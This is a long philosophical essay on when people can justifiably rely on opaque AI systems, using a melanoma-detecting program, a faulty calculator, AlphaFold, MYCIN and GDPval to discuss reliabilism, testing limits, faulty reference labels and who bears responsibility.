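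Even so, answerability seems to matter more for testimony than for expertise. A botanist who tells nobody what she knows and answers to nobody may still know more about mosses than anyone else.

Answerability helps a patient largely because it means someone will look into a mistake. People can get some of this benefit without blaming the machine. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* recommends that AI agents be falsifiable as well as competent, and that developers build infrastructure for tracing and verifying what the agents produce.

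### A calculator that prints 13

Suppose you enter 7 + 5 on a calculator and it shows 13. A repairer opens it and finds that the wire for the last binary digit is stuck at 1. The correct sum is 1100 in binary, or 12, but the display receives 1101, or 13. The calculator still gives 7 for 3 + 4, but it also gives 7 for 3 + 3, because the fault raises every even total by one. Even with the wire stuck, the current follows the laws of physics.

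Suppose a toy company needs a device for a game in which players raise even totals to the next odd number. It could sell this calculator unchanged, and 13 would be the correct answer. If somebody freed the wire, the players would complain that the calculator was broken. Examining the circuit alone can't show whether it is faulty, because the same circuit that gives an accountant wrong answers works correctly for a player.

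This is the starting point for an argument with roots in Wittgenstein:

1. Whatever a calculator prints, it prints according to physical laws, which it can't break.
2. So 13 is an error only by a rule that people hold the calculator to.
3. To follow a rule, and not just behave as the rule requires, something must be able to treat its own results as right or wrong by that rule.
4. A calculator can't do this, so it doesn't follow the rules of arithmetic. People follow them when they use it.

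In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein asked whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagined a machine that had come into existence by accident and that produces the right answer to a multiplication when an animal walks across its keys. He thought signs belong to mathematics only if people also use them outside it, as when they count apples or pay bills.

Freiman and Miller quote the philosopher Bernard Williams, who made a related point about assertion. If something interrupts the route from a machine's inner state to its printout, the machine has gone "mechanically wrong", but it hasn't lied. Brandom's work suggests another way to put the difference. A piece of metal can't be wholly copper and wholly aluminium, but a person can wrongly claim that it is both. The stuck wire is like the metal, and there is a mistake only when somebody claims that 7 and 5 make 13.

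Boisseau (2024), in *The Metonymical Trap*, applies a similar idea to the words we use about machines. She argues that physical descriptions can be literally true of both people and machines, as when a man or a crane lifts a crate, but that intellectual descriptions are literally true only of people. When we apply intellectual descriptions to a machine, we are using metonymy, which means naming one thing to refer to another connected with it, as when we say that the kettle is boiling to mean that the water is. On this view, "the calculator added up the bill" is short for saying that somebody added it up with the calculator. The trap is to forget this and think that the tool itself performed the action.

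*The Metonymical Trap* starts from a mistake that Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker find in neuroscience: crediting a part with what only the whole can do. The essay notes that a clock indicates the time, but its face alone does not. Similarly, a person constructs hypotheses but her brain doesn't, because a brain shows none of the behaviour that goes with constructing them.

Boisseau's account fits the calculator better than it fits the mole program. An accountant who adds with a calculator could have done the sum without it. If the doctor sees nothing wrong with the mole, saying that *she* diagnosed melanoma with the program gives her too much credit. Besides, the remark by Wittgenstein that Boisseau relies on allows us to speak of sight and hearing in a living human being and in "what resembles (behaves like)" one. A brain doesn't behave like a human being at all, but a chatbot that discusses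 a diagnosis behaves rather like a doctor, at least in writing.

Boisseau's talk *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, at the Collège de France, starts from Stéphane Chauvier's 2023 article "IA: le test de la déférence" ("AI: the deference test"). Boisseau objects to describing AI systems as "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses", and asks how to understand deference to a machine when people used to defer only to human experts.

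A machine can easily pass a test of deference that only requires people to accept its answer over their own. A shop clerk who gets 412 on paper and sees 421 on the till will usually correct the paper. But if the till shows 13 for 7 + 5, he will call a repairer. He defers to the till on long sums because he believes it follows the arithmetic he already accepts. A harder test would be whether a machine could persuade him that he had misunderstood the arithmetic, as a good teacher could.

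### Whether human experts borrow their standards too

If obeying physical laws and being judged by an outside standard meant that a calculator follows no rule, the same would be true of people. A child who writes 7 + 5 = 13 has a brain that obeys the laws of chemistry, and her teacher marks the answer wrong by a rule she didn't make. Experts are judged by outside standards too. Accountants didn't invent arithmetic, and a biopsy can show that even the best dermatologist is wrong.

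A defender of the argument can answer that the child learns to correct herself. She crosses out 13, writes 12, and later corrects other children. No single person sets the rules of arithmetic, but people who have learned them maintain them by correcting themselves and each other, and a calculator takes no part in that. This is a good answer, but it makes the argument depend on whether a thing can apply the standard to its own work rather than on where the standard came from.

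Measuring instruments fall somewhere in between. Freiman and Miller describe the historian Hasok Chang's account of early thermometers, some containing mercury and others water, which agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists adjusted them to agree as closely as possible, chose the ones they thought best, and used those as the standard for the next generation. Official time now comes from a weighted average of several atomic clocks, none perfectly steady. The clocks correct one another, but people decide how much weight each one gets.

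Suppose an engineer also lets the calculator check itself, by adding a second adding circuit that works correctly and a light that comes on when the two circuits disagree. The light would come on for 7 + 5, but it would be a warning only to someone who wants ordinary sums. For players of the odd-number game, it would just mark every even total. Simple self-checking therefore does not change the argument. Freiman and Miller similarly observe that automatic error control looks for irregularities without trying to establish whether they make sense. In their example, a man planning his first trip abroad asks his credit card company to open his card for foreign use, and an algorithm blocks the card because the request is unusual. They accept that machines able to monitor their errors intelligently would be a reason to rethink quasi-testimony.

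Chatbots can now do much of this. A chatbot can often find the wrong line in a long calculation, state the rule that the line breaks, and redo everything that depended on it. If a user insists that 7 + 5 is 13, it can disagree and count to 12 to show why. When a child does these things, we say that she is following a rule. The chatbot's standard came from its training, but that doesn't set it apart from the child, who learned hers at school. Self-correction was also supposed to be enough for following a rule, so requiring a rule-follower to care about being wrong, or to belong to a community that holds her responsible, adds a further condition, which is answerability or something like it.

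The argument is therefore much weaker against a system that can find and explain its own mistakes than against a calculator. It still applies to the mole program. If the biopsy shows that the mole was harmless, the result goes into the patient's file, but the program will give the same photograph 83% again unless somebody retrains it.

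## Whether a record of accurate results is enough

The doctor could judge the program only by how often it has been right, without deciding whether it is an expert. If it beat the dermatologists at a good hospital in a careful trial, she may think she needs no other reason to believe it. Some philosophers largely agree, though they ask for more than one good trial.

### Justification from a reliable process

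Goldman, whose definition of an expert many philosophers use, also developed *process reliabilism*. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, and you can expect this without knowing how the machine works. You couldn't expect it if a bad machine had made today's cup by luck.

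Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations and called the result *computational reliabilism*. They hold that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, even if it is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. She can't show that it is reliable by following the calculation, so she needs evidence from outside it. Durán and Formanek name four sources:

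- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements of the world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. One team compared two simulations of an epidemic, one that represented individual Italians and another that represented whole populations linked by travel.
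- *A history of successes and failures.* Programmers keep using methods that have worked and tend to drop those that haven't.
- *Expert knowledge.* Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, because one expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

Goldman's theory requires the process to be reliable, but doesn't require anyone to show that it is. Durán and Formanek add that a researcher who relies on a check needs reasons to think the check is reliable too. They call this a "retrospective reliability chain" and admit that they can't say where it ends. For the doctor, the chain might lead from the program's score to the trial, then to the biopsies behind the trial, then to the pathologists who read them. The addition seems sensible because, without it, a doctor who believed the program on a hunch would be as justified as one who had studied the trial, provided the program happened to be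 reliable.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to algorithms in general, including machine learning. He thinks of reliability as a tendency rather than a past record. What matters is how often the program *would* be right over an appropriate range of cases, and a trial is only evidence of that. He sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator":

- *Technical performance* includes accuracy, error rates and how well the program copes with a new domain.
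- *Computer-based scientific practice* concerns how well the program incorporates the concepts, theories and expertise of its field.
- *The social construction of reliability* covers the debates and repeated tests through which scientists and other people accept or reject a program.

None of these guarantees reliability, and Durán warns that a program may be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the US market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' best judgement.

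### A face classifier with a high score

Durán's main example of why accuracy isn't enough is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 730 showed people who were wanted or convicted. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" assigned at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original score was genuine.

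Durán replies that a person's face does not justify the belief that he is a criminal, however well the network sorts the photographs. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network includes no knowledge of either.

He is surely right about the network, but the example is awkward for his theory. He defines a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time. If the network did that, it seems a reliabilist would have to believe it. A better objection is that the test doesn't show the network is reliable. If the criminals' photographs came from police files and the others from the web, the network could get a high score by recognising where a photograph came from. Random labels wouldn't reveal this, because they would also break the link between label and source.

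The test also included a far higher proportion of criminals than the network would encounter on the street. If it classified 95% of both criminals and non-criminals correctly, and one person in 100 was a criminal, then among 10,000 people it would identify 95 of the 100 criminals and wrongly label 495 other people as criminals.

Durán's second type of indicator is useful here even if only accuracy matters in the end. Dermatologists know that cancer changes how a mole looks, so it is no surprise that a program can detect melanoma in a photograph. Nothing comparable is known about criminals' faces, so if a program scores highly at identifying criminals from photographs, people should check whether it is relying on a shortcut.

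### Why a good test score may not carry over

Duede, who argued that neural networks are unlike familiar instruments, also denies that a track record can by itself justify believing a network. The record of deep learning as a whole doesn't help, because nobody knows how many attempts have failed. A particular network's test score is better evidence. Builders usually get this score by setting aside a random sample of their examples before training, then testing the trained network on that sample.

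The test examples therefore come from the same source as the training examples. For the mole program, this means the same clinics, the same cameras and doctors with the same habits. If those doctors laid rulers beside suspicious moles, a program that looks for rulers will do as well in the test as it did in training.

Networks that do equally well in a test can also behave very differently in use, which researchers call *underspecification*. Suppose the company trains its program twice, from different random starting numbers. Version A learns to judge the mole's border, while version B learns to look for a ruler, which doctors laid beside 95% of the cancerous moles and 5% of the harmless ones. Both versions get 95% of the test right, so the scores give the company no reason to prefer either. But in a clinic that photographs every mole with a ruler to record its size, A does as well as before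 and B calls every mole cancerous.

Duede's remaining worry is about rare cases. Real data often have "fat tails", meaning that extreme or unusual cases are much more common than on a bell curve. Suppose there are 1,000 unusual kinds of mole, and each accounts for one mole in 10,000. Together they make up a tenth of all moles. A test on 1,000 moles would include about 100 unusual ones, from only about 95 kinds, so the program would never have been tested on the other 905 or so.

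Such a test would still give a fair estimate of the program's average error rate, as long as the doctor's patients had the same mix of moles as the test. It would be little help in judging the program's result for a patient with one of the 905 kinds, or its error rate at a clinic where those kinds were common.

Duede points out that scientists can examine how a transparent model represents the world and work out where it is likely to fail. They cannot do this with an opaque model, which makes the limits of its reliability harder to find.

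The company could deal with some of these problems without looking inside the network, by testing it on photographs from clinics that supplied no training examples, or on photographs of the same mole with and without a ruler. Either test could distinguish A from B. But someone has to suspect rulers before testing for them, and an engineer who could read the network might find a cue nobody had thought of. So Duede's argument is strong against the usual kind of test but weaker against testing in general.

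### How much a perfect score proves

Even a perfect score leaves room for error. Suppose the program makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent tests. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a result is

(1 − p)^1000.

A program with an error rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without an error, and a program with a higher rate has a smaller chance. After a perfect score on 1,000 tests, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than about 0.3%. For a health service that screens ten million photographs a year, that could still mean 30,000 mistakes annually. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without an error.

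The tests have to be independent, so ten photographs of the same mole provide much less evidence than photographs of ten different moles. The result also applies only to cases like those tested. If 20 of the 1,000 moles were cancerous, the program had only 20 chances to miss a cancer. By the same calculation, a program that found all 20 might still miss up to 14% of cancers.

### Software with too many paths to test

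In *Software Intensive Science*, Symons and Horner (2014) argue that software is harder to test than most things scientists study. A program often contains instructions such as "if the patient is under 18, go to line 100", which create two possible paths. Two such branches can create four paths, and three can create eight. Symons and Horner estimate that software has about one branch for every ten lines. A program of 1,000 lines, which is short, would then have 100 branches and 2^100 paths, or about 10^30. Testing them all at one path per second would take about three trillion times the present age of the universe.

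A trained network may have few branches of this kind in its code, but an artificial neuron with a threshold works like one, because its inputs either reach the threshold or don't. A hundred of these neurons can have up to 2^100 combinations of on and off.

Scientists who want to know how accurate a thermometer is can take about 100 readings and use statistics to estimate the errors in the rest. Symons and Horner say that this requires the errors to behave like random variables, which nobody can assume about software, because a mistake on one path through a program may have no effect on any other. In *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (2019), they add that running a program for a long time and counting its failures doesn't solve the problem, because it covers only a tiny share of the paths. Testing the program in small pieces doesn't solve it either,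 because putting the pieces together creates new paths that nobody has tested, as Symons and Alvarado point out in *Can we trust Big Data?*

Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, compares the problem of a program's untested paths to a familiar one in the rest of science, where researchers also infer general laws from a limited number of cases, as when they conclude that dropped stones fall without having tested every stone.

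The comparison seems fair if the doctor only wants to know how often the program makes mistakes. If it makes no errors on 1,000 moles chosen at random from her clinic, the 0.3% limit holds for that clinic however many paths the program has. A path that the program rarely takes for her patients' moles can't cause many errors there. But the limit may no longer hold if something changes. For example, a trial held in March won't reveal a fault that appears only on 29 February.

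Symons and Horner's argument is stronger where a single failure could be disastrous, because no practical amount of testing can show that a large program is free of errors. Durán mentions the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses because of faults that inadequate testing had missed.

A good record can also end because the world changes, or because the makers change the program. Google Flu Trends, which Symons and Alvarado discuss, estimated the spread of flu from Google searches. It missed the 2009 pandemic, so Google revised it. In one later period, the revised version overestimated flu 100 times out of 108. One of several explanations researchers have offered is that Google kept altering its search engine, which influenced what people searched for and so changed the data behind the estimates.

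### Who is left to trust

The doctor hasn't run the trial herself, so she depends on the people who did. Koskinen, who argues that opaque AI breaks the networks of trust in science, is concerned with this kind of dependence. Scientists have to trust their colleagues' value judgements as well as their honesty and care. Someone who designs a cancer test, for example, must decide how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer cancers.

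Koskinen describes a view on which a scientist may use an instrument she doesn't understand if someone else understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves her trust. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers in the same way. But the developers of an opaque network don't know what choices are built into the way it sorts pictures, so Koskinen argues that they can't take informed responsibility for them.

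Koskinen gives the example of a small, colourful sticker that researchers designed to fool image classifiers. The classifiers labelled any picture containing the sticker as a toaster, whatever else it showed. The reason isn't entirely clear, but she says biased training data had nothing to do with it.

Koskinen accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque programs, but she objects that they explain only why scientists may rely on the programs and don't discuss responsibility. She also considers whether a scientist and her program could count as a single extended agent. If the scientist must be able to monitor the program's workings, an opaque program can't be part of such an agent. If she doesn't have to, nobody is responsible for part of what the agent does.

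Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that "taking responsibility" for a system can mean either understanding everything that bears on its outputs, or designing, monitoring and controlling it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Peters thinks only the second, weaker meaning is reasonable. Parents have to answer for the damage their three-year-old does, although they can't follow what happens in his brain. Scientists don't fully know what happens in their own minds either, so by the stronger standard they couldn't take responsibility even for their own conclusions.

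The child is a weak example because parents who pay for a window their son broke accept liability for what he did, but don't vouch for what he says. Koskinen made a similar distinction in her answer, which Peters quotes. She agreed that developers can be morally and legally responsible for an opaque tool, but denied that this lets them take informed responsibility for its results. She wants someone who can explain, if asked, the criteria behind a classification.

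Peters's example of the scientist is stronger. A radiologist who explains her diagnosis may leave out an influence she didn't notice. Her colleagues still accept the diagnosis if she can point to signs of disease in the scan and has a good record. Peters asks developers for similar grounds for trusting a model. It should be accurate, experts should have tested it, scientists should have helped design it, and someone should keep monitoring it. He also wants explanations that are reasonably faithful to how the model works. Developers can test an explanation by masking the part of a picture that it highlights and checking whether the model does worse.

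This answers much of Koskinen's worry about value judgements. The mole company can measure how many cancers the program misses and how many false alarms it gives, on light and on dark skin, and it can take responsibility for selling a program with those results. It can't take responsibility in this way for effects that nobody has thought to measure.

### AlphaFold's blind test

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. AlphaFold2 is a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which affects what the protein does in the body. Biologists can usually determine the order of the amino acids far more easily than the shape, which can take long and expensive laboratory work to measure. They know of no general principle from which they could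 work out the shape.

Since 1994, an experiment called CASP has tested methods of predicting these shapes every two years. The organisers give teams the amino acid sequences of proteins whose measured shapes aren't yet public, and the teams predict the shapes. Assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements without knowing which team made which prediction. The International Union of Crystallography's *DeepMind and CASP14* reports that in 2020 AlphaFold2 scored above 90 out of 100 on about two-thirds of the test proteins, so those predictions were about as accurate as laboratory experiments.

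Ortmann concludes that scientists can rely on an opaque system if compelling tests have established that it is reliable for their purpose. On his account, they also need competent testers they can trust, but nobody has to understand everything the network has learned.

This is a good answer to Koskinen, partly because CASP is a good test. DeepMind couldn't fit its network to answers it didn't have, and the assessors were independent of the company. A doctor has less reason for confidence if the mole program's makers chose the test photographs and scored the results themselves.

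Duede's worries still apply to some extent. By 2020, the main public database held about 170,000 protein structures. AlphaFold has now predicted more than 200 million, and nobody will measure most of them. CASP uses proteins that laboratories managed to measure, and the rest may be different. Researchers have also found small changes to a protein's sequence that drastically alter AlphaFold's prediction, although changes that small usually have little effect on a real protein. AlphaFold does estimate its confidence in each part of a structure, which shows biologists where to be careful.

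Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, thinks computational reliabilism doesn't fully account for AlphaFold, because experts have no theory or measurements to check its new predictions against. She also doubts that a track record alone can turn a prediction into scientific knowledge. If you hold one of a million lottery tickets, you can be almost certain you will lose, but you don't know that you will. Similarly, if a "science guru" had often predicted Nobel-worthy discoveries, his next prediction wouldn't yet be scientific knowledge.

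Zakharova nevertheless concludes that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge. She argues that it uses principles of protein folding that no human can access, and that science as a whole can know something that no individual scientist does.

Philosophers have long argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (2024) argues that if this is sound, the success of systems like AlphaFold2 is likewise best explained by their representing important aspects of the world accurately. This argument is only as strong as the case against other explanations. For example, a program that judged moles by looking for rulers in the photos could succeed for years without representing anything about cancer. AlphaFold2's success on unpublished structures makes a shortcut of this kind less likely, but doesn't rule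 one out.

Most biologists can use AlphaFold without deciding whether its predictions count as knowledge. *Scientific slop* says that researchers valued the result rather than the process. Drug researchers may use a predicted structure to design molecules and then test the promising ones in the laboratory. If the structure was wrong, the molecules will probably fail, and the researchers will have lost time and money.

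### Whether the doctor knows

A doctor may not have a later test that would reveal a mistake in time. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) consider a doctor who uses an opaque AI system to predict the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. He has evidence that the system is reliable. They argue that even if its prediction is correct, he doesn't *know* that it is, because the system could be malfunctioning, he can't check its output, and a lot is at stake. He would be right by luck, and they hold that you can't know something by luck.

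Many philosophers explain this with a *safety* condition, which says that you know something only if you couldn't easily have been wrong. Suppose a clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago and you look at it now. You will believe the right time, but you would have been wrong if you had looked a few minutes earlier or later. Schmidt and colleagues propose a version called Safety*, which they apply from the doctor's perspective. They argue that, for all he can tell, his belief could easily be false despite the system's good record.

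This argument may also count against ordinary laboratory tests. A doctor can't check a cholesterol result by looking at it either, and laboratory machines sometimes fail. If she still knows her patient's cholesterol level, it is probably because the laboratory regularly tests its machines on samples with known values. A hospital could likewise test an AI system every morning on old cases with known outcomes. This would catch many malfunctions, though it might not catch a mistake about one unusual patient. The threat to the doctor's knowledge seems to be the lack of any check on her patient's result, and opacity matters because it removes one possible check.

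She can also act sensibly without knowing whether a mole is cancerous. If the program gives it 83%, she can reasonably order a biopsy as long as a large share of moles with such scores turn out to be cancerous. She should want stronger evidence before she skips a biopsy because a suspicious mole got a low score. An unnecessary biopsy usually leaves a small scar, but a missed melanoma can kill. The same record may therefore be good enough for ordering biopsies but not for skipping them.

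### Trusting a system that nobody can explain

Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, describes a related dispute among philosophers over whether people can appropriately trust an AI system that nobody can explain. Baron claims they can, given a "sound inductive basis", which means good enough evidence from past cases. Fan replies that opacity makes such systems unsuitable objects of trust. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan thinks.

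If trust just means reliance, Baron's claim is plausible. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and their experience with patients gave them good reason to prescribe it.

If trust means the stronger attitude that can end in betrayal, Fan is right that the program isn't a suitable thing to trust, but the reason is that it can't betray anyone, not that it is opaque. A short, completely transparent list of rules for diagnosing moles couldn't betray the doctor either. The people who ran the trial could betray the doctor, for example by leaving out the clinics where the program did badly.

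## Human judgement as the measure of a machine

The people who ran the mole program's trial needed correct answers to compare its results with. If three dermatologists supplied those answers by looking at the same photographs, "95% accurate" means only that the program gave the same answer as they did 95% of the time. They may have been wrong about some of the moles, and the program would have been marked wrong for getting those right.

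A reference standard is the set of answers testers use to score a system. It is a human standard if those answers are people's judgements rather than later outcomes, measurements or formal checks.

### Four ways to score an answer

| Way of scoring | Example | What a high score shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with expert labels | Dermatologists label 1,000 photographs, and testers count how often the program gives the same answer | The program answers much as those experts do | Whether the experts are right, or whether the program is better than they are |
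| Blind preference | Dermatologists compare two reports on a patient without knowing that a program wrote one of them | Experts like the program's work at least as much as a person's | Whether the report they prefer contains a mistake that none of them noticed |
| Later outcome or measurement | A pathologist examines the mole under a microscope, or researchers follow the patient for five years | The program's answers fit what happened | How it does on patients whom nobody followed up |
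| Formal check | A computer checks every step of a proof | The conclusion follows from the starting assumptions | Whether those were the right assumptions |

A formal check is the strictest of these. Suppose a hospital's dosing program comes with a proof that it never recommends more than 50 milligrams of a drug. If a proof checker accepts the proof, the limit holds for every possible patient, including kinds that no trial would have covered. It makes no difference whether a person or an opaque network wrote the proof. But the checker can't establish that 50 milligrams is safe, because that is a medical question. A formal check also can't settle whether a mole is cancerous, since nobody can write down exact rules from which the answer follows.

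When testers can check a machine against a measurement, as in the blind test of AlphaFold, they don't have to rely on experts' opinions. In medicine, though, the outcomes a machine is tested against often depend on human judgement. For example, a pathologist has to decide whether the cells under her microscope are cancerous. Treatment can also prevent testers from learning the outcome. If a surgeon removes every mole with a high score, nobody finds out how those moles would have developed.

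### A faulty answer key

Suppose testers have labels for 1,000 moles, each marked "cancer" or "harmless", and 900 of the labels are right. A perfect program's answers match the 900 right labels and differ from the 100 wrong ones, so it scores 90%.

A second program is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the labellers' mistakes. It agrees with 855 of the 900 right labels and with 5 of the 100 wrong ones, where it happens to make the same mistake as the labellers. That is 860 labels in all, so it scores 86%. A third program copies every mistake the labellers made. It scores 100%, although it is right about only 900 moles, the fewest of the three.

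If *a* is the program's true accuracy and *q* is the accuracy of the labels, and the mistakes are independent, then

score = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

Testers who knew *q* could use this to calculate the true accuracy from the score. If the labels are right 90% of the time, a score of 86% means a true accuracy of (0.86 − 0.1)/0.8 = 95%. But testers usually don't know *q*, and they can't be sure that the mistakes are independent.

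A very high score can even be a sign that a program is repeating errors in the labels. No program with independent mistakes can score above 90% against these labels. A program that scores 97% disagrees with only 30 labels, so it must agree with at least 70 of the 100 wrong ones. Its true accuracy is between 87% and 93%.

Training makes this kind of copying likely because it rewards a network for matching its labels, whether or not they are right. A network can easily learn a mistake that the labellers make consistently, but it can't learn their random slips, since nothing in the photograph predicts them.

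The effect on comparisons with people is worse. Suppose the testers also give the 1,000 photographs to another dermatologist, who is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the labellers'. By the same arithmetic she scores 82%. The program that copies the labellers beats her by 18 points, so the company could truthfully report that it had outscored a dermatologist, even though it is right exactly as often as she is.

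Testers may answer that several experts labelled each photograph and that they agreed. Having several labellers does help if their mistakes are unrelated. If each of three is right 90% of the time, the majority is right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

But suppose the three learned from the same textbook, which describes one harmless kind of mole as cancer. This kind makes up a tenth of all moles, and they make no other mistakes. They will agree about every mole but be right about only 90% of them. The labellers with unrelated mistakes are unanimous about only 73% of the moles, yet their majority verdicts make a better answer key. The same problem arises with Goldman's guru, whose thousand disciples all agree.

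Testers sometimes drop the photographs that labellers disagree about. This may make the answer key more accurate, but it also makes the test easier by removing the kind of mole on which a doctor is most likely to want a second opinion.

### Five tools at one hospital

Buyers may discover these problems only after choosing a product. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital. They sat in on 31 meetings and held 22 interviews while 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, decided whether to adopt five AI tools. One tool estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand, one outlined brain tumours, one sorted chest X-rays by urgency, and two looked for breast cancer.

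The tools' reported scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.989 on scales where 1 is perfect. At first the managers looked mainly at these figures and at the qualifications of the people who had made the labels. The chest tool's labels came from four radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience. For the bone age tool, the developers had averaged three specialists' estimates. When the hospital then tried the five tools on its own patients, none met expectations.

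The brain tumour tool did obviously badly, and one manager complained that its outline included half the scalp. But when the group looked at their own expert's outline, they found fault with that too and argued about how each of them would have drawn it. Bone age was also hard to judge, because radiologists use different atlases of hand X-rays, and the same radiologist may read the same X-ray differently on another day. For the chest tool, the managers decided to count an enlarged heart as "normal" rather than "abnormal". Reclassifying a condition like this can raise or lower a tool's score even though the tool stays the same.

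The disappointing trials are hard to interpret. For most cases, the hospital scored the tools against the opinions of one or two of its radiologists. A mismatch could mean that a tool didn't work well on patients there, or that the hospital's radiologists followed different conventions from the people who made the original labels. One manager said of the usual standard, "is the radiologist right? We don't know!" Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that puts diagnostic errors in radiology at 10% to 20% of cases, so labels with a 10% error rate would not be unusually bad.

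They argue that labels capture experts' "know-what", the answers they give, but leave out their "know-how", the practices that help them cope with uncertainty. For example, the developers of one breast cancer tool reported that it beat radiologists by 0.11. The radiologists in the study hadn't looked at the patients' earlier mammograms, because the developers wanted to give people and program the same information. Radiologists regard skipping earlier images as malpractice in ordinary work, so the tool was compared with experts who weren't working as they normally would.

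This is a good objection to the labels and the comparison, but a weaker one to the tools, because a program might reach the right answer without doing what an expert does.

The hospital went ahead with three tools and left the future of both breast cancer tools open. Yet the breast cancer tools were the ones for which a good standard existed, biopsies and long-term follow-up, though the hospital found this too expensive to obtain for most cases. The managers never settled how accurate the tools were, but they could still judge the consequences of a mistake. One manager thought the existing method for brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would be better. A radiologist would still read every chest X-ray, so a false alarm from the chest tool would only move a patient up the queue.

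### Asking experts to judge the work

When several answers are defensible, testers can ask experts to judge the work itself instead of comparing it with an answer key. A famous early example is the evaluation of MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics. MYCIN was not a black box, since its knowledge came from specialists and it could explain its advice if a doctor asked. An earlier evaluation had been hard to interpret, partly because the judges might have been biased and partly because they disagreed about the best treatment.

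Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, therefore hid the source of each prescription from the judges. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, two less senior doctors and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions wrote down what they would prescribe and then rated all ten prescriptions for each case. They didn't know that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

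| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges approved, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable germ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

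MYCIN did better than the average Stanford specialist, who got 55.5%, but it beat the best one by only two ratings out of 80. The judges also disagreed. In one case MYCIN chose penicillin, as four of the eight judges had. The other four had prescribed a second drug as well and rejected penicillin alone, so MYCIN's choice did not win a majority.

The last column uses a different standard, which is whether the prescribed drugs covered the germ that laboratories eventually identified. By that standard the lowest-rated specialist did better than the highest-rated one. But a doctor could get a perfect result in this column by giving every patient every drug. The doctors who treated the patients never missed a germ, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, and one drug or none would have been enough in six of those. Neither standard shows whether the patients would have recovered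 on MYCIN's advice, because nobody used it to treat them.

MYCIN was "better than experts" in that eight outside specialists approved of its prescriptions slightly more often than the human prescribers'. The conditions were generous to the humans, who had no time limit and could use textbooks. But nobody could examine the patients, and someone else had already picked out the relevant facts for the summaries, which is a large part of a doctor's skill.

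*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, used blind judging on a much larger scale. Professionals in 44 occupations, averaging 14 years of experience, prepared tasks based on their own work, such as producing spreadsheets, slide decks and reports. A typical task took a person about seven hours. For 220 of these tasks, graders from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a person and a model, usually spending more than an hour on each comparison. They judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

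Two graders who looked at the same pair agreed 71% of the time. Suppose that one piece of work in each pair really is better, that there are no ties, and that graders make unrelated mistakes. If each grader is right with probability *q*, then

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71,

which makes *q* about 0.82. A model whose work was better on every task would then win only about 82% of the comparisons, and one that was better on 40% of the tasks would win about 44%. Mistakes by graders pull every result towards 50%, so they make a weak model look closer to a professional than it is. Of course, some disagreements may be matters of taste in which neither grader is mistaken.

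The judging wasn't completely blind either, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Appearance also affected the results. Claude did especially well on layout and came first, ahead of GPT-5, which did especially well on accuracy. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when the researchers gave it extra instructions, mostly about checking its formatting.

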